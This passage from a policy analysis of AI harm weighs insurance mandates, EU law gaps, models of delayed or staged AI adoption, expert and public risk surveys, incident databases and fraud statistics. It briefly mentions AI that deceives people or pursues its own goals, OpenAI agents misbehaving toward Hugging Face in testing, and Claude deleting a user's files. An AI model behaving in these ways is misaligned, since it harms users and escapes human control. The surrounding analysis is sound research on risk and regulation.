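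Compulsory insurance can discourage risky activity even when the insurer can't tell how careful a company is, because a company that runs more of a dangerous service pays a larger premium. Insurance does much less for fraud victims who can't identify the developer to sue, because insurers pay only when someone brings a claim. A company that expects to escape lawsuits will therefore still take too little care.

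In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) expects insurance to reduce harm most where the victims are not customers and the losses could be catastrophic. He thinks market pressure and liability already do much to reduce harm from small product accidents. He therefore favours requiring a few frontier developers to insure against catastrophes only. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it covers, would inspect them and could fund safety research. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned.

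Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the question. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, and have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. A mutual with very few members also has almost no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so the 1% in the example would be a guess. Compulsory insurance is most promising where an inspector can check something specific, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft, and least promising where nobody yet knows which precautions work.

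### Losses too small to sue over

Lawsuits may not deter even a wealthy company if each customer loses only a little. For example, a shopping app with 20 million users might learn which urgent-sounding offers tempt each of them, and so lead the average user to waste €5 a year. Together they would lose €100 million a year, but nobody would hire a lawyer over €5. Customers can sometimes combine small claims into one case, but the company must still have broken a law.

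*Collective Societal Risks* (Kommerskollegium, the Swedish National Board of Trade, 2026) argues that European Union law has a gap because lawmakers designed most of it around faulty products, illegal content and identifiable injuries to individuals. A recommendation system can comply with these rules while its effects add up across millions of people. Several companies may contribute to the same effect, so a regulator can't identify a single violation or culprit.

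In the board's example of "buy now, pay later" offers, a system learns that discounts with a deadline attract clicks, so it shows more of them and gives less space to quality reviews and long-term cost comparisons. In another example, a user who pauses over a video about weight loss starts to see more extreme videos and less medical advice. Each offer or video can be legal on its own. The board sorts such effects by whether they distort the information people receive, how they interpret it, or what they do.

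The board notes that the EU's law against unfair commercial practices concentrates on whether a business distorts consumers' purchasing decisions. It fits the shopping app better than the gradual effect of weight-loss videos on how teenagers see their bodies. Other EU laws already take scale into account. For example, online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties, and competition authorities can act against minor practices that companies repeat often enough to distort a market.

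The board makes a stronger case that the legal gap exists than that it allows much harm. It accepts that researchers still disagree about the size of "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already agree with, and that evidence on how such influence affects trade is limited. One study it cites is an experiment on political mobilisation with 61 million participants, which can show that a platform influences behaviour but not that shoppers lose money.

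To estimate the loss, a regulator could require the shopping app to show a randomly chosen group of users an ordinary list of products, and compare what this group and the other users spend and later regret. The board wants regulators to use the existing duties of large platforms and the existing bans on manipulation, and doesn't propose new legislation. It also wants regulators to have better access to company data. Without that access, a harm of €5 per person could go unnoticed indefinitely.

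### What a delay is worth

After choosing a tool, a government must still decide whether to act before the evidence is complete. Suppose a new AI product has a 10% chance of being harmful. It would bring society a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 400 if it is harmful. Waiting a year would reduce the gain by 10. A trial at one-tenth of full scale would bring a gain of 1 during that year if the product is safe, or a loss of 40 if it is harmful. The government could then stop the product or let it expand.

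| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 | 50 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400 | 41 |
| Run a trial that reveals the truth | 0.9 × (1 + 90) − 0.1 × 40 | 77.9 |

Immediate release looks attractive if the only alternative is never to release the product. Waiting a year is much better if people learn in that time whether the product is harmful, because the government can then avoid the loss of 400. If they learn nothing, the government will release the product anyway and lose 10 of the gain. With these numbers, waiting is better than immediate release only if a harmful product has more than a 22.5% chance of being exposed during the year. A government that calls for a pause should therefore be able to say what it expects people to learn during it.

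If only use can reveal the harm, waiting is worth 41 and the trial is worth 77.9, so the trial is the best choice. It is worth slightly less than a wait that reveals whether the product is harmful, because a harmful product injures some people during the trial.

Economists have built general models of this decision, which differ mainly in how society learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns as time passes, no matter how few people use the technology. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and after a disaster some sectors cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harmed students.

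In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that one is coming. Suppose people start by seeing a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and that such a disaster would take five years to appear on average. After five years without one, they should lower their estimate to about 4%. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain outweighs the expected loss from being unable to stop using it after a disaster. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, go slowly, and speed up as the estimated probability falls.

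Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement increases the potential damage. Rapid improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result depends on the damage being large enough to outweigh the benefits in the affected sectors, and on people learning more about the technology as time passes. It can reverse in the early years.

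Unregulated companies may adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. In the model, taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. If a government can't tailor them, it may do better to ban the technology temporarily in the sectors where it could do the most harm. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would provide some of the same protection without a new law, but only in sectors that happen to adopt the technology slowly.

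Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of exposing a harmful technology equals the share of potential users who adopt it. Adoption by all of them is certain to expose the harm, but a trial with one-tenth of them exposes it only one time in ten. At that rate, the trial in the worked example would be worth 45.5, less than immediate release. A small trial can therefore be worse than no trial if it usually misses the harm and falsely reassures people.

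How fast to adopt the technology then depends on whether people can reverse the decision. Suppose it brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, does damage of 4 per period, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If people learned nothing from using it, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25%. If they can learn from use and then withdraw, Gans's payoffs justify full adoption up to about a 39% chance of harm, because even a bad first period provides useful information. (The formula in his draft gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.) If they can't withdraw, full adoption makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 15%, and partial adoption is best when it is somewhat higher.

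Neither assumption fits every AI harm. Before anyone buys a model, a laboratory can test whether it writes working malware. OpenAI was still testing its agents when it discovered what they would do to Hugging Face. The problem with Epic's sepsis tool became clear only after hospitals used it, and emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to appear. A government that applied one timetable to all of these would act too slowly on some and too quickly on others.

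*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however selfish it is.

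They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at the level the regulator would choose herself on the information she has. She raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives. If the company knows no more than she does, the result can be no worse than if she had chosen the scale herself. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it probably has a reason to expect bad news, and its caution helps everyone. In the worked example, the cap would be one-tenth of full scale for the first year, and the regulator would raise it only if the trial went well.

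Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only this policy both gives that guarantee and never leaves the regulator wanting to switch to a plainly better one later. A company therefore can't expect to escape the cap by waiting for her to change her mind. The same kind of policy still works best if society uses the extra time to reduce the danger, for example by developing vaccines or passing better laws. The policy is a formal version of Collingridge's small steps, but its guarantee covers the worst case, so it may not do best on average.

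### Rivals, victims and weak regulators

These models have one society making one decision, but a real government may worry that another country will overtake it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) adds a deadline, set by how long a country can delay before a rival catches up, and asks whether a developer can meet it while keeping the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

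In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would start out about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. If safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months when it gets all of a developer's computing power, reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the rival allows 12 more, so the developer has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, reaching the ceiling would take more than 30 months even with all the computing power, so the developer could not keep both promises.

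One policy he examines starts with a period of pure safety research and then repeats the original development path. If research is just productive enough for the policy to meet both limits, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so as forecasts they are no more reliable than those judgements. The relationship between them is more informative. Extra time protects people only if someone uses it for research that works, and a rival limits how much time there is. In this analysis the rival only sets a deadline, but a real rival might slow down in return or speed up in alarm.

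The models of adoption also add everyone's gains and losses together, so a policy counts as an improvement if investors gain 100 and patients lose 50. That total does not show that the patients are protected, though it may be a sensible way to decide whether society should adopt a technology. The patients would still need compensation or a rule that kept them out of danger.

The most serious omission from Koh and Sanguanmoo's model may be the weakness of real regulators. In the model, the regulator can observe how far a company has scaled up its technology and can impose a penalty large enough that nobody breaks the limit. A real agency may lack the staff to measure scale, or may need a new law before it can stop anything. Governments have often taken years to act on much simpler products.

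For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US experts to assess 11 types of legal and policy measure over several rounds. The experts were least hopeful about strict measures such as mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. The panel was small and answered in early 2025, before the incidents of 2026, but a speed limit would require the powers that these experts doubted.

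In the worked example, the trial was worth 77.9 because the government could stop the product if it proved harmful. If the government saw the harm but had no legal power to prevent expansion, the same trial would be worth only 41.9, less than releasing the product to everyone on the first day.

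## What experts and the public expect

The worked examples of delay and insurance assumed a known probability, such as a 10% chance that a product is harmful. Nobody can calculate such a probability for severe harm from AI, because there are too few past cases. Governments and insurers have to rely on what informed people believe, so it matters whom researchers asked and what they asked.

### A panel of 272 experts

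*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is one of the most detailed attempts to collect such beliefs. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

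The panel considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, to show how bad the harm was likely to be by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
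| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Worldwide democratic collapse |

A loss of $100 million counts as severe on this scale, though it would have little effect on a large country. The catastrophic level is closer to harm that affects a whole population.

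The experts considered two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", governments and organisations take no extra measures against AI risks. In this scenario, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave 21.5% to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, hacking computers or helping design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or an accident. They gave 21% to people deliberately using AI to cause harm through weapons and cyberattacks.

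In the other scenario, where governments and organisations adopt "pragmatic mitigations", the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for both of these risks. It fell from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to release AI before it is safe. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the concentration of power (11%, down from 18%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

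These percentages can't simply be added together because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks were mostly different descriptions of the same few events, the chance might be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure.

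The experts also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how exposed different groups are to each risk and how much responsibility each group has for dealing with it. They usually rated the exposure of AI users, and of people affected by other people's AI, at 4 or 5, and that of companies that supply computing power or data at 2. They gave the highest responsibility ratings to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected people got only a 2 or 3 for responsibility because, as one expert put it, they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk.

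Saeri and colleagues note that disagreements about exposure are mostly factual, while disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. A high responsibility rating means the experts think governments should act, not that they expect them to. One of the 24 risks was "governance failure", in which regulation cannot keep up with AI, and the experts gave it about a 14% chance of leading to catastrophe under business as usual.

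### Why the percentages are hard to interpret

At the catastrophic level, a loss of $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths. This values each life at $100,000, which few people would accept. An expert who imagined a deadly pandemic and one who imagined years of online fraud could both have assigned their points to this level, so the 21.5% is not the probability that AI will kill a million people.

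Financial losses can also reach $100 billion without a dramatic event. Americans reported almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed the threshold, although AI caused only an unknown part of those losses. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because estimates already put the annual damage from some of the risks above that. The change left a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels of the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

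The survey defined "pragmatic mitigations" only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI", without naming any law or enforcer. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing, and another a licensing system with inspectors. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would distort the answers. Because the description was so vague, the fall from 21.5% to 12% shows that these experts believe something affordable would help, but it is weak support for any particular policy.

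The size of the fall is hard to interpret, even as a measure of what experts believe. Risks that started with a high probability had more room to fall. Experts who have just read that governments are making cost-effective efforts also have an obvious reason to give a lower number the second time, whatever they think of real governments.

The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for AI's lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Their knowledge is useful, but people often choose to study a danger because they already think it is serious. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 invitations the researchers could track led to a completed survey. People who think the risks are exaggerated may have been less willing to take part.

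In one question, all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose that category. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, although specialists had ranked it 20th for severity. This category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, so experts may worry more about ordinary product harm than the severity ranking suggests.

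Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis. Two people out of 272 could not have changed most of the averages much, and self-selection is a more serious concern.

Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study, so the results do not contradict each other. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, a 2% risk and a 20% risk would count as consistent, even though a government might declare an emergency only over the second.

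### What other forecasters were asked

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance.

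Both groups thought that such an event, if it ever happens, has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' probability that it ever happens gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These results are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The Delphi panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. This may be partly because the Delphi scale included gradual losses and damage to democracy, whereas the institute asked about an event. The Delphi panel may also have included more worried people. Neither survey shows how much each explanation contributes.

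The 62% forecast includes events too small to count as severe harm to society, such as a single AI-caused train crash that killed 50 people. Still, the forecasters mostly expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, which can affect far more people. Most of the victims would be third parties, whom lawsuits and product labels protect least.

The institute also asked about a much larger disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the chance of AI causing this at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. With rapid progress, the figures rose to 1% and 5%. Some forecasters gave low numbers because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Those low numbers partly depend on regulation working, so they are not independent evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

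Combining the slow and rapid forecasts would require knowing how likely each scenario is. The panel's earlier answers are awkward to use for this because panelists estimated what share of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to treating those shares as probabilities.

Anyone can make a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus. In January 2025, the 135 people who had answered its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* put the chance at 75%. The event needed to cause only 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a faulty trading program that lost $1 billion could qualify without injuring anyone. The question excludes deliberate misuse, such as fraud.

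Averages can hide large disagreements. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

| Who answered | What would count | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
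| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss | 2030 | 21.5% (business as usual) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | An event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid progress) |
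| Metaculus users | An AI malfunction causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 75% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's opposing groups | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% (concerned) or 0.12% (sceptics) |

In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. This shows widespread worry but not when the researchers expected the harm. According to Saeri and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report catalogues threats ranging from biased algorithms to the loss of human control over AI. A threat's inclusion can show that experts take it seriously, but doesn't establish how probable it is.

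### Powerful AI and harmful AI have different dates

Forecasts of when AI will match human ability are about what AI will be able to do, but people often cite them as forecasts of harm. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

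The two answers together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Yet when the institute asked about harm a few weeks later, the experts gave a 50% chance that a major AI-driven disaster, if one ever happens, would come by 2035. So they did not think AI needed to match the best professionals before it could do great damage. On their view, a country that waited for AGI before protecting its power grid would probably act too late.

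People can also expect powerful AI soon without expecting it to cause harm. Of the same experts, 57.5% predicted that AI would have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, and another 35% chance that it would rank higher. The AI Futures Project's prediction of self-improving AI is also about capability. Any harm would depend on what the AI did and whether anyone could stop it.

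Small changes in a survey question can move experts' forecasts by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The researchers may have been thinking about slow adoption when they read "occupation", or may not have had settled views.

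### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

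More recent forecasts had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The date by which the researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

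The forecasters of 2022 overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The case for expecting change sooner than forecast therefore applies to AI capability, not to technology in general.

Superforecasters' larger errors on AI progress don't show that they were wrong to worry less about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and none of the subjects the institute lists for those 38 was severe harm caused by AI. So although the forecasters predicted AI capability poorly, there is almost no record of how well they predict harm.

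In the tournament, the median of the group's predictions was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so one famous person's probability deserves less weight than a panel's. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules, such as extending the current trend, though extending a trend is not much help for a harm that has none.

### When experts expect governments to act

In the 2026 survey of major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

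The experts' median date for a restriction is about five years earlier than their median date for a major disaster, if one happens. This gap is weak evidence that regulation will arrive in time, because a government could restrict one model and leave dozens of others on sale, and the restriction might not affect systems already running in hospitals or power stations. The forecast is also compatible with the doubts that Romanosky and colleagues' panel had about comprehensive federal action in the United States.

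It also matters whether a government acts before or after a product is released. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this as a restriction on release because the models were already out. Forecasters who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary caution would take the place of government action and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after it goes on sale.

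### What the public expects

Ordinary Americans are more pessimistic than experts about AI's overall effects, but they think major disasters are less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 42% of the public predicted a positive impact on the country over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. In the survey of major risks, the public gave a 35% chance of AI causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, just over half the experts' figure. They also did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037, seven years later than experts did.

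Someone can consistently hold both views. They might expect AI to make work less secure and friendships shallower without ever causing a disaster. Two thirds of both the public and the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. An expert might expect a serious cyberattack and still think better medicines will outweigh it.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports gloomier views from a February survey of 5,119 adults. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative impact and 31% expected it to be equally positive and negative. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, at 48%, although younger people use chatbots more. The gap between Pew's 16% and the institute's 42% shows how much the results depend on the sample and the question.

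Neither figure shows when people expect the harm. People who fear an AI-designed virus next year or a slow loss of jobs by 2045 would all tell Pew that they expected a negative impact. Pew also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but that doesn't show when they expect harm either. In a poll for The Economist the same month, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs available.

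### Why trust is not a test of regulation

Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. It also found that 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Despite the overall rise, the two parties moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. During that time, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. If both groups had been reacting mainly to how well the same government regulated AI, their answers should have moved in the same direction.

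In a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (cited in The Next Web, 2026). This gap appeared two months into the new president's term, too soon for any AI policy of his to have made consumers measurably safer or less safe.

The wording of the question also affects how sceptical the public appears. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% had a lot or some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust. That is a nearly even split, whereas the 67% suggests a large majority of sceptics.

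Even if trust did not depend on party or wording, it would be a poor measure of how well regulation protects people, because they rarely see the harm that a rule prevents. Suppose one regulator quietly makes a bank fix a flaw that criminals would have used to rob 10,000 customers, while another gets publicity for fining a chatbot company that then changes nothing. People might well trust the second regulator more, even though the first protected more of them.

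Public distrust is equally weak evidence that regulation fails. The bank's customers would be safer even if all of them had told Pew that the government could not regulate anything. Distrust could still affect the outcome indirectly, because people who expect no help from a regulator may not report fraud to it. The regulator would then learn about the next flaw later.

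## Counts of harm already occurring

Counts of incidents, losses and injuries should be firmer evidence than forecasts and opinion polls, which show what people believe about AI. But most counts include only harms that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors decide which cases qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the number of incidents at 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual number was under 100 until 2022.

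The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection with much less human involvement. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software groups news articles into events, and language models then pick out the relevant ones. An "incident" has caused harm, while a "hazard" could plausibly lead to harm. In January 2026, the monitor found 435 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The Stanford report republishes both counts, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

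The OECD does not verify the articles used in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and it defines incidents and hazards broadly. In November 2026, the monitor listed as an incident that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although he got them back. The hazards included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The monitor's total of about 18,935 incidents and hazards is therefore a poor guide to how many people AI has hurt.

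A count of incidents also ignores their size. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The AI Incident Database combines reports about the same event, so all those images could count as one incident, the same as a single bad answer from a customer service chatbot.

### Why a count can rise without more harm

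According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters an incident database only if someone detects it, recognises that AI was involved and reports it, and the database picks up the report. If half of all harms passed each of these four filters, one in 16 would be recorded. If people then recognised AI's involvement in three quarters of cases instead of half, the count would rise by 50% with no additional harm. The count in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025.

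Press attention could plausibly have an effect of that size. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's method may add to the effect, because its monitor is likely to count an article that appears more than four days after an event as a separate event. A scandal that stayed in the news for a month could therefore add several events to the count.

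Counts can also miss a real increase. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. A newspaper might report on the first lawyer to cite a case that a chatbot invented, but probably not on the five-hundredth.

Incident databases are more likely to record a dramatic injury to an English-speaking consumer than a slow loss of privacy in a country with few reporters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases also over-represent large companies because they are more visible. Yet according to Booth, nobody had identified the developer in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a scam spreads on Facebook, the press names Meta but usually not the tool that made the fake video. A victim who wanted to sue the tool's developer would also have trouble identifying it.

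The OECD tries to adjust for media attention by dividing the number of AI incidents by the number of AI events in the news. Its website says this share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the monitor, describes it as stable. Neither result shows that AI is getting safer, because the share would fall if newspapers doubled their coverage of AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

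A better denominator would be how much people use each kind of system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes borrowing methods from disease surveillance. Its model divides incidents by an estimate of use, corrects for delays in reporting, and uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from changes in attention.

Until such rates exist, comparing types of incident is more informative than the total, because growing interest in AI should raise all types to some extent. Booth reports that incidents of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. A language model sorted the incidents by type, and researchers had not fully validated its sorting. Journalists may also have become more interested in scams. Still, the rise is so large that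 some of it is probably real.

### What fraud victims report

Fraud is better documented, because victims can usually say how much they lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024.

The FBI's 2025 report also separately counts complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. The FBI did not record this category in 2023 or 2024, so there is not yet enough data to identify a trend.

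| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance scams and similar | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
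| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, so it can include scams that used no AI and miss some that did. The victim of a swindler who advertised a non-existent "AI trading robot" would mention AI in the complaint, even if the swindler used none. An accountant who pays a fake invoice after a flawless email from "the boss" cannot tell whether AI wrote the email. This may partly explain why AI appears much more often in complaints about investment scams than in those about business email.

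The FBI thinks the gap between the $632 million in investment losses where victims mentioned AI and the total of more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but there would be the same gap if most swindlers didn't use AI. To find out, investigators would have to examine a random sample of scams, including those whose victims never mentioned AI.

Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Much of this difference is due to investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI and make up a larger share of the AI complaints. Among investment scams, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall.

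Growth in total fraud is also a poor measure of AI's effect. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 57% a year, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared. From 2022 to 2025, they grew by about 27% a year. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals can't show whether it did.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, publishes a separate total of reported scam losses. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, it combines reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. The FTC's total probably overlaps with the FBI's, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

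The FTC's figures also show why counting complaints is not enough. According to the FTC, losses rose by 25% in 2024 while the number of reports was stable, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. In 2025, losses rose by about another 25%. The number of reports rose from 2.6 million to roughly 3 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). The FTC attributes much of the growth in losses to people who lost $100,000 or more.

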